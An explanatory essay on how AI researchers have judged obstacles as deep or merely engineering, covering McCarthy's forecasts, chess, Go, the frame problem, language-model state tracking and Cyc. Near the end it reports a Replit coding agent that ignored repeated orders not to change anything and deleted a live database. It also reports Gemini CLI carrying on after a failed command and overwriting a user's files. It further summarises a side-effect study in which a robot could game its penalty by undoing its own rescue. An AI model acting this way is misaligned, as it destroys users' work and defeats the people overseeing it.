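# How AI researchers have judged whether an obstacle is deep or merely engineering

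## What it means to call an obstacle deep or merely engineering

AI researchers call an obstacle "merely engineering" when they expect more work, more data and faster computers to overcome it, and "deep" when they think overcoming it will take a new idea. This judgment affects which projects get money and how soon people expect results, and researchers have to make it before they know whether it is right.

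For half a century John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named the field, wrote about whether AI's obstacles were deep or merely engineering, and he nearly always concluded that new ideas were needed. In 1955 he and three others sought funding for a summer study at Dartmouth College. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, granted that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but held that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". They thought the problem was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of existing machines. By 1974 McCarthy thought it almost certain that human-level AI, meaning programs that solve problems and achieve goals as well as people do, would take conceptual breakthroughs. In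 a draft encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1978) said the breakthrough had to address existing programs' lack of a general view of the world or of actions and events.

In a set of lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) asked whether more of the same would be enough to reach human-level AI, such as computers another 1,000 times faster, more axioms of the same kind in Cyc (a large hand-written store of everyday facts), or bigger neural nets. His answer was "No." He thought the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas, and he expected that his own would not be enough. His estimate of when human-level AI would arrive was "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years."

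The range is that wide because, if the missing piece is an idea, nobody can predict when someone will have it. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, reported that most AI researchers also thought new ideas were needed and that the date therefore couldn't be predicted. He went further than many of them in thinking that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them.

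Among the researchers who gave dates, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who began programming computers for general intelligence in the mid-1950s, expected quick progress. Their General Problem Solver treated every problem as one of turning one expression into another through a set of permitted steps. McCarthy's *From Here to Human-Level AI* attributes their optimism to too small an idea of what there was to do. The reliability of such a forecast depends on how completely the forecasters have identified the obstacles, and they can only account for those someone has already noticed.

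### Three claims inside one word

Overcoming a deep obstacle requires a new idea or a changed understanding, however much labour, data or computing power people apply to existing methods. An engineering obstacle can be overcome with more of those resources or by refining existing methods. The "merely" that usually accompanies "engineering" is misleading, since an engineering obstacle can take decades and cost billions to overcome.

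People often use the word "deep" without distinguishing three claims: that a problem needs a new idea, that it needs a great deal of work, and that nobody will ever solve it. McCarthy's 2007 article describes different people holding each of these views. He wrote that most researchers thought new ideas were necessary. A few expected to reach human-level AI by writing very many programs of the current kind and assembling vast stores of facts, which would take a huge amount of work but no new idea. He also reported that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said AI is impossible.

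Nearly every serious obstacle requires both work and new ideas, and the two needs are hard to separate in practice. In an interview in Johnson (1984), *The State of the Art*, McCarthy allowed that AI might "fall to brilliance" and need only one Einstein. He thought it more likely that AI resembled genetics, which took about a century to get from Gregor Mendel's pea plants to the double helix and needed several new ideas and a great deal of patient experiment along the way. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes to McCarthy a 1978 quip that AI would take 1.7 Einsteins, several more physicists of the rank of Maxwell and Faraday, and three-tenths of the Manhattan Project's budget. To call an obstacle deep is to claim that money and work would not overcome it without new ideas.

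Claims of impossibility are often narrower than they sound. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can guarantee to solve every problem in certain areas of mathematics. The physicist Roger Penrose later argued from such results that computers cannot do what people do. McCarthy replied that people cannot guarantee to solve every problem in those areas either. The proofs concern worst-case success, which means doing well on every input, including those an opponent picks. Mathematicians rely on something closer to average-case success, which means doing well on typical inputs, and a theorem can rule out worst-case success without ruling that out.

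Nearly every advance contains some novelty, so it is hard to say what counts as a new idea. A workable test is whether the person who made the judgement would have recognised the eventual solution as a bigger or tidier version of something that already existed. Some important cases remain borderline under this test.

### The methods in dispute

Symbolic AI programs draw inferences from explicit facts and rules written in a logical or similar language. A program acts when it can infer that an action will serve its goal. Expert systems brought this approach into business in the early 1980s. To build them, interviewers questioned specialists and wrote down what they knew as if-then rules. Johnson reproduces a rule from MYCIN, a 1974 program for diagnosing bacterial infections of the blood: if the infection is primary bacteremia, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism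 probably entered through the gut, then there is "suggestive evidence" that the organism is bacteroides. McCarthy credited MYCIN with doing better than practising doctors so long as users respected its severe limits. It had no representation of patients, death, or events in time.

A neural network learns from examples instead. It consists of layers of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. During training, a procedure repeatedly measures the network's error on examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Nobody writes down the rule the network ends up following, and often nobody can work out what it is afterwards.

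A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, then usually trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Almost any knowledge, whether of grammar, geography or people's motives, can help predict the next word, so the model learns a good deal that nobody set out to teach it. Scale means the size of a model, of its training data and of the computation used to train or run it. Developers have increased all three enormously since the early 2010s, and prediction errors have fallen fairly smoothly as a result. Arguments about deep obstacles have since become largely about what more scale will do.

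### How to score an old judgement

To score a judgement one needs to know who made it, when, about which version of the problem, and what happened afterwards. What happened can take four forms:

- Solved as stated: somebody answered the problem in its original terms.
- Dissolved: a change of method, or more scale or data, meant that systems no longer met the problem.
- Returned in a new form: the original version went away, but a recognisably similar failure appeared in later systems.
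- Still open: the problem stands much as researchers first put it.

The essay *AI prediction case study 1*, which assesses the Dartmouth proposal, adds that assessors should judge a prediction by its original wording and the knowledge available at the time, ignoring later clarifications.

The rule excludes evidence even about McCarthy. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In the 1984 interview with Johnson, McCarthy himself recalled that progress had been slower than he had hoped but perhaps no slower than he had expected. Both accounts are retrospective, so neither can be scored as a prediction from 1963.

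Chess shows why the version matters. McCarthy's 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* responded to a sceptical survey of AI that Sir James Lighthill, a hydrodynamicist, had written for Britain's main funder of university science. Chess programs then worked by tree search, which meant examining possible moves, the replies to them, and so on, then scoring the final positions. McCarthy predicted that master-level play would take more than improvements to this method. A program would have to recognise the patterns that players regard as chess ideas, and would probably have to break a position into parts and combine the results. Three years later a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota open tournament and earned a Master rating.

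McCarthy was unimpressed, and pointed out in 1978 that the program ran on an extremely fast computer and looked at hundreds of thousands of positions before each move. More computing power, applied to an existing method, had overcome the obstacle and reached a level of play that he had thought would need something else. He then restated his claim: "Champion level play without excessive computation will require new ideas."

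McCarthy's 1978 restatement was a different claim from the one he made in 1974, though a reasonable one from his point of view. He valued chess as geneticists value the fruit fly, for what it could reveal about mechanisms. In 2007 he was still arguing that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to match people, its designers do not understand how to do the task efficiently. The 1974 claim was wrong, but whether the 1978 claim was right depends on how much computation counts as excessive, and he gave no figure.

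The East Asian board game Go illustrates why a claim that existing methods will fail should be assessed separately from a claim about which idea is missing. In the 1974 review McCarthy wrote that a successful Go program would "certainly" need the ability to split a problem into subproblems, and he gave the same diagnosis in 2007, when Go programs were still very weak. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals. It combined tree search with neural networks that evaluated whole positions. Its developers did not program in a procedure for dividing up the board, though the trained networks may have learned to do something similar internally. McCarthy was right that the methods that worked for chess would not carry over to Go, but he seems to have been wrong about which idea was missing, at least if he meant one that programmers would have to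 supply.

McCarthy also considered "Bigger neural nets?" and answered "No." Language models are neural networks vastly larger than any that existed in 2004, and they do much of what his slides listed as missing, such as taking in new information without a redesign and reasoning about what would have happened if things had gone otherwise. But they differ from the older networks in more than size. Most use the transformer, a network design from 2017, and nobody can say for certain how far the designs of 2004 would have gone at present scale. In the same slides, McCarthy was more generous to approaches that imitate biology, including neural nets. He thought they "should work eventually" if they became more general, and that a learning system might reach human-level performance without giving anyone the understanding he was after.

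His answer may still be correct if "bigger" means the same networks with nothing changed but their size. But most of his audience probably took him to mean that progress would not come from growth in size, and that claim has held up poorly.

The claim that an obstacle is deep is much easier to disprove than the claim that it is merely engineering. If engineers overcome an obstacle with existing methods and a larger budget, whoever called it deep was wrong. But if researchers call an obstacle engineering and overcome it only after someone has a new idea, they may still have been right, because the old methods might have worked with ten more years or a thousand times the computing power. Long, well-funded failures are therefore better evidence that an obstacle is deep than short failures on small budgets.

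### Which obstacles people remember

Obstacles become famous largely because somebody called them deep. The frame problem, which is how a program can represent what an action leaves unchanged, has a name and a literature. A difficulty that programmers cleared away in three months rarely gets a name, and few people write histories of difficulties that everyone expected to be small.

A history built only from the famous cases would be misleading. Suppose researchers judge 100 obstacles, calling 20 deep and 80 easy, and that half of the 20 and a quarter of the 80 turn out to be deep. The researchers then missed 20 of the 30 deep obstacles. A historian who looks only at the obstacles they called deep will find ten correct warnings, ten false alarms and no misses. Similar numbers would produce the same distortion. Selecting cases this way would also make bad rules of thumb look better than they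 are. If every case on the list needed a new idea, for example, the rule "always say deep" would get a perfect score.

The remedy is to include problems that researchers expected to be easy. In the Dartmouth proposal, for example, McCarthy and colleagues listed language, abstraction and self-improvement among their topics, and thought that ten people could make "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems in a single summer. Machine translation is another example. Programmers began working on it in the 1950s, and McCarthy recalled that it took some years for people to see that a program has to understand what it is translating.

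Chess is in the sample because it seemed deep to early researchers but turned out to be mostly engineering. Open Philanthropy quotes a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which says these researchers believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. Programs then reached grandmaster level mainly by searching faster. Early researchers also expected seeing and moving to be much easier than chess, but they proved far harder.

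## The frame problem: saying what an action leaves unchanged

In 1969 McCarthy and a fellow computer scientist, Patrick Hayes, tried to prove in formal logic that one person could talk to another by looking up a phone number and dialling it. To complete the proof, they had to add an assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the phone book. They saw that longer plans would need a great many such assumptions, and called this the frame problem.

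Over the next 20 years or so, logicians made the problem manageable. Meanwhile, philosophers came to think there was a much harder underlying problem of how any thinking creature picks out what matters. People who called "the frame problem" deep often meant a different problem from those who called it shallow.

### Why effect rules are not enough

The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has two actions, with one rule for the effect of each:

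- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is in position p.

Suppose object A starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but only its position follows from the rules for painting and moving. The painting rule gives A's colour immediately after the painting, and neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. A program using these rules therefore can't infer that A is still blue after the move.

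The obvious fix is to add "frame axioms", which are rules about what actions leave unchanged. Here two are enough: moving an object keeps its colour, and painting it keeps its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties need almost M × N frame axioms. With 100 actions and 500 properties, that is about 50,000. Most of them are trivial. In their lecture slides *Actions*, Brachman and Levesque (2005) give the example that electing a new prime minister of Canada does not change an object's colour.

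A single rule that nothing changes unless there is reason to think so would be much better. Ordinary logic can't express such a rule because it is monotonic, which means that adding a premise can produce new conclusions but never remove an old one. A program that has concluded that a moved object keeps its colour must be able to withdraw that conclusion if it learns that the object landed in a pot of paint. The programmer can't list every such exception in advance.

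McCarthy and Hayes sketched a few possible solutions, including an operator meaning "normally", but warned that these might be useless.

### The Yale shooting problem

By the early 1980s researchers had built several nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. In McCarthy's version, called circumscription, the programmer labels as "abnormal" any case in which an event makes a fact stop being true, and the logic limits abnormalities to those the premises require. Many researchers assumed that something like this would solve the frame problem.

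Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested that assumption at Yale on a very short story. A fact persists through an event unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact. At the start, a person is alive. Loading a gun makes it loaded, and shooting the person with a loaded gun kills them, so the shooting is abnormal with respect to their being alive. Someone loads the gun, waits, and then shoots.

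The intended conclusion is that the gun stays loaded during the wait and the person dies, which involves one abnormality, at the shot. The premises also allow a second outcome, in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives. They give no reason for the gun to unload, but this outcome also involves one abnormality, at the wait. Neither outcome's list of abnormalities contains the other's, so circumscription accepts both, and a program cannot conclude whether the person lives or dies.

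Hanks and McDermott got the same result with two other nonmonotonic logics and with a different notation for time. They traced it to the order of assumptions. People start at the beginning and assume that each event is normal until something forces them to stop. The unwanted story comes from starting at the end, assuming that the victim survives, and working backwards. Yoav Shoham and Vladimir Lifschitz had each just proposed a logic that could prefer the earlier assumptions and so get the right answer.

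Hanks and McDermott thought this gave up the original hope that a general logic would deliver common-sense conclusions by itself. Now somebody had to work out the right conclusions first and then tailor the logic to fit them. "The real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion," they wrote, meaning the rule for choosing between stories. Even the tailored rule was fragile, because nobody would assume the gun was still loaded if several years passed before the shot. McCarthy accepted that circumscription gave the wrong answer in such cases, and wasn't sure whether to change the logic or the premises.

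In 1986, a researcher could reasonably have called the logical problem deep. Able people had worked on it for 17 years, and their best tools had failed on a story with three events.

### Reiter's solution

Five years later Ray Reiter published a solution in ordinary logic. He organised the rules by property instead of by action. For each property, the programmer lists every action that can make it true and every action that can make it false, and then declares the lists complete.

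In the notation that Brachman and Levesque use, do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. For a property F, let P(a, s) be the condition under which the action makes F true, and N(a, s) the condition under which the action makes F false. The "successor-state axiom" for F is:

F(do(a, s)) ≡ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

In words, F holds after an action exactly when the action made it true, or when it held already and the action did not make it false. For colour this becomes:

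Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ≡ a = Paint(x, c) ∨ (Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d (a = Paint(x, d) ∧ d ≠ c))

An object has colour c after an action if the action painted it c, or if it already had colour c and the action did not paint it another colour. If someone paints A blue, it is blue by the first condition. If they then move A, it is still blue by the second condition, because moving it does not paint it another colour.

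This approach needs fewer rules because the variable a ranges over all actions, so one axiom for colour covers moving, opening doors and elections. The programmer writes one successor-state axiom for each of the 500 properties and, for each of the 100 actions, one rule giving the conditions under which it is possible. The programmer also states that actions with different names are different actions. This brings the total from about 50,000 rules to a little over 600. The axioms stay manageably short as long as only a few actions affect each property.

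The programmer must declare that the lists are complete. If moving an object into a pot of paint can change its colour, the programmer has to rewrite the colour axiom. Someone still has to go from "I know of no other cause" to "there is no other cause", but a person does this while writing the rules. The method also assumes that each action has a definite outcome, which excludes tossing a coin. Reiter acknowledged such limits, and his title offered "a simple solution (sometimes)".

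Lenhart Schubert had already been developing the approach, and his *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* describes Reiter's version as an elegant and useful extension of it. So the solution took some new thinking about how to arrange the rules, but no new kind of logic. Neither more computing power nor hiring people to write frame axioms would have produced it.

Using the rules still took a lot of computation. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, separates the "representational" problem, which successor-state axioms solve, from the "inferential" problem of drawing conclusions efficiently. A program with 500 axioms has to apply each one ten times to work out the full state of the world after ten actions, and most of these steps only show that a fact hasn't changed. Thielscher's own rules instead describe the difference between one state and the next. Practical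 planning programs had used a cruder version of this approach since STRIPS in 1971, which kept a list of current facts and let each action delete some and add others.

Later researchers extended the solutions to actions that overlap, have uncertain results or set off further changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

### The problem of relevance

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the wider problem with a story about three robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the first robot pulls the wagon out. The robot knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along.

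The designers make the next robot deduce the consequences of its actions before it acts. The bomb explodes just after the robot has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their last robot sorts consequences by relevance so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off while it is still adding to its list of thousands of things to ignore.

Reiter's axioms would let a programmer state briefly that the walls keep their colour, but would not help a robot recognise that the walls are not worth thinking about. Dennett called this problem of knowing what to ignore "a new, deep epistemological problem", one that philosophers could have noticed without computers but had missed for generations. He thought it concerned human minds as much as machines. People make a midnight snack without checking whether opening the fridge will cause a nuclear explosion,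 and nobody could explain how they avoid the question. Dennett also suspected that solutions to the narrower problem of stating what stays the same might only move the difficulty somewhere else.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor claimed that the frame problem "goes as deep as the analysis of rationality". In science, evidence from any field may bear on a hypothesis. Fodor thought everyday belief was similar, so anything a robot knows might bear on what its next action will do. If so, a programmer cannot safely decide in advance which facts the robot should ignore, and the robot has what Fodor called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He concluded that there was a fundamental barrier to explaining belief as computation.

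Fodor also questioned the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so switching the fridge off changes a property of every particle in the universe. The assumption holds only for a sensible choice of properties, and somebody has to explain what makes a choice sensible.

It is difficult to make a robot consider only what is relevant to its situation, because relevance changes with the task. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. If it is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot. If it is cleaning, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now clear. The programmer could write rules for recognising the task, but those rules would have to pick out the relevant features of a wider situation, and so on. Hubert Dreyfus called this a "regress of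 contexts".

Drew McDermott, who helped formulate the Yale shooting problem, answered that working programs already coped by "letting sleeping dogs lie". They update the facts that an action changes and ignore the rest, so they don't have to examine their whole memory after every movement. But suppose a robot takes a cup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard. If the robot updates only the cup's position, it will still look for the spoon in the cupboard. The strategy works if someone has already decided which facts an action might change, but how to decide that was the original question.

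McDermott also pointed out that people make such mistakes. They have limited time and stop reasoning before they have considered everything, so it seems unfair to require more of a robot. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a guarantee. Fodor replied that people nevertheless stop in roughly the right places, and that appealing to human limits does not explain how. I think his reply was right about what was missing in the 1980s.

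Some researchers tried to avoid the regress by giving up stored descriptions of the world. In the late 1980s Rodney Brooks began building robots that responded directly to what their sensors picked up, and the logical frame problem never came up in his work. Dreyfus was only partly impressed. He wrote that such robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they reacted to a few fixed features and could not tell when a feature's significance had changed.

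As late as 2020, the philosopher Lisa Miracchi argued in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research* that the usual computational version of the problem was insoluble. Miracchi's example is the rule that you bring a gift when a colleague invites you to dinner. The invitation may be spoken or written, in countless wordings, and the gift may be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. The rule depends on what the invitation and the gift mean, but a computer responds only to the form of its inputs, so Miracchi expected formal substitutes for meaning to work only in narrow settings.

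Language models now apply the dinner rule to almost any wording. This is strong evidence against the prediction about behaviour, but not against Miracchi's further claim that real intelligence involves a mind and perhaps consciousness.

### What language models do instead

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to compute how much each earlier word should influence its handling of the current one. Training sets the numbers that determine this, and nobody gives the model rules about relevance. The regress of contexts, in which choosing a rule requires another rule, therefore doesn't arise. But it's also true that no programmer has listed an action's effects and declared the list complete, so nothing guarantees that the model will keep track of what an action changed.

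Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Each problem described a starting state, such as which crates were on which pallets, then a sequence of up to 19 actions, and asked what was true at the end. In one condition the model answered directly. In the other it first extracted the starting state and the actions, then rewrote the whole state after each action in a separate call, and answered from the final state. Wu and Liu also gave it a description of what each action required and did. Some of the largest gains and losses were on a benchmark called ActionReasoningBench:

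| Model and task | Direct answer (% correct) | Step-by-step updates (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, effects of actions, "Mystery" puzzles | 45.5 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o, state tracking, crates and trucks | 73.7 | 94.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, state tracking, "Mystery" puzzles | 75.9 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, state tracking, "Visitall" grids | 80.0 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, effects of actions, "Grippers" puzzles | 84.6 | 59.6 |

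Writing out the state usually helped the stronger models, but it hurt performance on the Visitall grids. Wu and Liu suspect this is because the starting state there lists every connection between locations, so the model had to copy a long text correctly at each step. GPT-4o-mini often did worse with the method than without it.

Wu and Liu sorted the typical errors under three old headings. The frame problem covered cases where an unrelated object changed state, or where an object that should have changed did not. The ramification problem concerns indirect effects. For example, a model would move a block onto the table but not infer that the block underneath was now clear. The qualification problem concerns the conditions an action needs, and models sometimes added an unnecessary condition and labeled a possible action impossible.

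The headings describe the symptoms of the models' errors better than their causes. McCarthy and Hayes could not write the rules briefly enough, whereas these models were given the rules and applied them unreliably. Failing to update something that an action did change isn't the frame problem in the 1969 sense. The scores are also rough, because Wu and Liu found many wrong answers in the benchmark's answer key and could correct only those they noticed. All three models date from 2024, and models have improved so much since then that the error rates are a poor guide to current ones.

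It is harder to test whether a model can pick out the relevant facts than whether it can keep track of them. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, asked models to act as a city guide and gave them ten facts, including a broken-down car, a building that might collapse, free ice cream at a shopping mall and mimosa in bloom. The model had to decide which facts affected the route to the library, then revise its advice after a path closed and the user asked to go on to a museum by train. Out of 60 points, OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The small open models scored between 0 and 28.

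These numbers are weak evidence. Each model answered a single prompt five times, and the only grader was GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested. The prompt included no map, so no route could be shown to be right or wrong. More seriously, Oka had already done the hard part by listing the ten facts. Dennett's robots had to find the one fact that mattered among everything they knew, which is much harder than sorting a short list.

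### Side effects

A similar problem appeared in AI safety, but it lay in specifying what people want from a system rather than in what the system can predict. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot carrying a box across a room. If its reward depends only on where the box ends up, the robot loses no reward by knocking over a vase on the way. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything else in the room that the robot should not disturb.

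The natural remedy is a general penalty for changing things, which turns the common-sense assumption that most things stay the same into an instruction to keep them that way. The designer then has to choose what to compare the world with. If the designer chooses the starting state, the robot has a reason to stop people from moving anything. If the designer chooses what would have happened had the robot done nothing, the robot may have a reason to undo its own work. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind described a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. After collecting the reward, the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, since the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing.

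Fodor's fridgeons are a problem here too, because every movement changes countless things that nobody cares about. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed measuring changes in what the agent can do. Their method picks some auxiliary goals and estimates how well the agent could achieve each one after a given action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the average size of the difference. In 2020 they reported that even one randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects in SafeLife, a game with simple moving patterns. That is encouraging, but a game has far fewer things to break than an office computer, and developers of language-model agents have relied mainly on training, permission prompts and restricted access.

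An AI agent can still be wrong about what its actions have changed. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. By Gupta's account, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent did not check and carried on as if it had worked. When told to move a file to a folder that doesn't exist, Windows renames the file instead, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before it. Gupta had not told the agent to keep the files intact, but a human assistant would not have needed to be told.

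That failure differs from another in the same month, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. The agent disregarded Lemkin's repeated instructions not to change anything, so preventing the deletion would not have required better judgement about unstated wishes.

### How the two problems turned out

The logical problem was solved as stated. McCarthy and Hayes asked for a way to describe actions in logic without writing out everything that stays the same, and Reiter supplied one for actions whose effects are definite and fully listed. Most AI researchers have since stopped describing actions in logic, but the problem had already been solved by then.

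Dennett and Fodor were right that more rules would not solve the relevance problem, and in that sense it was deep. Fodor was probably wrong that computation itself was the barrier, since language models usually pick out what matters from very varied material without stalling like the last of Dennett's robots. The problem has returned in a form closer to the first robot's mistake. An agent acts promptly and sensibly but occasionally overlooks a consequence it could have foreseen. No one has explained in detail how a trained network selects what is relevant, so Fodor's question about how a mind could do it has only a partial answer.

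## Commonsense knowledge: from hand-written facts to language models

A program that could pick out the relevant facts would still need a source of facts. In 1958, eleven years before the frame problem had a name, McCarthy described the Advice Taker, a program that would store everyday knowledge as sentences in logic and work out what followed from them. For the next half-century, researchers disagreed about whether supplying that knowledge mainly required labour.

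### The Advice Taker

In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy counted a program as having common sense if it could deduce for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it knew and what people told it. His example was a trip to the airport. The traveller is at a desk at home, and the car is at home too. He set out seventeen premises, including that home and the airport are in the same county, that a person can walk between places at home, and that a person at the car can drive between places in the county. Given the goal of being at the airport, the program should conclude that the first step is to walk to the car.

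McCarthy wanted nearly all of these premises to be general knowledge already in memory. He thought storing a sentence like "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport" would be cheating, because a county with n places would need n(n − 1)/2 such sentences. For 100 places that is 4,950, and nobody memorizes such a list.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician who had worked on machine translation since the early 1950s, was in the audience. He said the paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He pointed out that a taxi might be cheaper and that the example ignored the time of the flight. His main objection was that a machine with "countless millions of facts" in memory would have to find the few that could serve as premises, and McCarthy had put off explaining how. Bar-Hillel did not think any program could take an arbitrary problem and divide all the facts in the universe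 into relevant and irrelevant ones.

McCarthy replied that the conceptual difficulties already arose in an example as small as the airport one, and that solving them would make it easy to add complexity. Bar-Hillel thought the added complexity was most of the difficulty. Later events partly supported both men. The frame problem appeared in an example of about the same size, but solving it did not make it easy to build programs with large amounts of everyday knowledge.

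### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960) made a similar argument about translation in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." To translate this sentence into a language that has different words for a writing pen and a playpen, a program must choose the right one. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so.

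Readers choose correctly because they know roughly how big things are. A writing pen is perhaps 15 centimetres long, a toy box is bigger, and a playpen is bigger still. Macklovitch (1995) pointed out that readers also have to reason about containment, since a thing can't be inside something smaller than itself. None of this is in the story or in a dictionary.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum did much to start research on machine translation, had suggested that the meaning of an ambiguous word becomes clear if enough of the surrounding words are visible. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true only for intelligent readers, who also use their own knowledge. He also showed how nearby words can mislead a program. If "inkstand" makes the program choose the writing pen in "The pen was in the inkstand", it will wrongly make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen".

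Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why someone couldn't just give the machine the knowledge. He said this would require a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". In his view, people know infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine infer the right ones at the right moment.

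Bar-Hillel admitted that sentences like the one about the pen might be rare in scientific writing, but argued that as long as they occurred sometimes, a person would have to check the output. He warned that a program that handled 80% of the ambiguities was not nearly finished, because the rest would take many times as much effort and a few percent could never be resolved. He recommended building machines to help human translators. Masterman (1959), replying from Cambridge, also settled for less than high quality, and argued that fully automatic translation that was "reasonably idiomatic" was feasible.

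Current language models translate the pen sentence correctly, so Bar-Hillel was wrong that no imaginable program could. He was right that the translation required commonsense knowledge that the surrounding paragraph did not contain. The models learn this knowledge from regularities in billions of other paragraphs, a source that neither he nor Weaver considered.

Bar-Hillel had been closer to right seven years earlier, when he wrote that high-accuracy automatic translation would need storage for trillions of bits, programming techniques that let machines learn, or some combination of the two (Bar-Hillel 1953). A language model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits.

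### Cyc: writing the encyclopedia by hand

In 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc to build something very like a universal encyclopedia. He had concluded that programs could not learn much or understand ordinary text until they already knew a great deal, so people would have to enter the first large body of knowledge by hand. He was betting that commonsense knowledge was an engineering obstacle, too big for a few graduate students but feasible for a well-funded team.

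In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to encode encyclopedia articles and, more importantly, whatever the writers assumed readers already knew. One of their examples was the pair of sentences "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. For Cyc to make the same inference, its builders had to encode the facts that people react only to events they are aware of, that news of famous people spreads widely, and that it is especially likely to reach their rivals.

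They based their estimate of the work on a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. At one paragraph per person per day, encoding it would take about 150 person-years, and they gave themselves roughly a decade. Each early article required dozens of new commonsense entries, but they guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to about one new entry per ten articles. In 1986 Lenat gave a larger estimate, that completing Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that.

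Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that a hundred person-years had gone into about a million hand-written axioms. They included the facts that you have to be awake to eat, and that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. The second fails during heart surgery, so the team had to redesign Cyc's language to attach each statement to the contexts in which it held. They also stopped assigning numerical certainties to most statements, because nobody really knew the numbers and the scheme became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing them. The project relied mainly on labour, but it also needed some new ideas. Lenat still chose not to look for a general theory of time, space or causation, and instead had the team write many small theories that covered the common cases.

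Lenat expected Cyc to have enough knowledge by the mid-1990s to start acquiring more through reading and machine learning. Writing rules by hand remained central long after that. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) describes a team that had spent 35 years "painstakingly" formalising tens of millions of rules. *Cyc*, Liu's obituary for the project, gives the totals after 40 years as 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

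Cyc took about as much labour as the upper end of Lenat's 1986 estimate and had 120 times his minimum number of rules, but it still did not do what he had expected. Its eventual commercial uses were modest. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc spotted a possible case of insider dealing by inferring from an organisational chart that two people who had once sat next to each other must know each other. For each new use, staff interviewed specialists and fed in documents, much as the builders of expert systems had done.

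After Lenat died in 2023, Marcus noted in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that many people who know of Cyc consider it a failure, but he credited Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. A defender could also argue that $200 million over 40 years is little by the standards of current AI companies, and nobody can rule out that ten times as many rules would have been enough. But Lenat had predicted that adding knowledge would become much easier as Cyc grew, and Liu found no evidence that Cyc ever reached that stage, though Cycorp's secrecy makes this hard to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, compared such projects to building a calculator by typing in sums one at a time.

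### A test designed to defeat statistics

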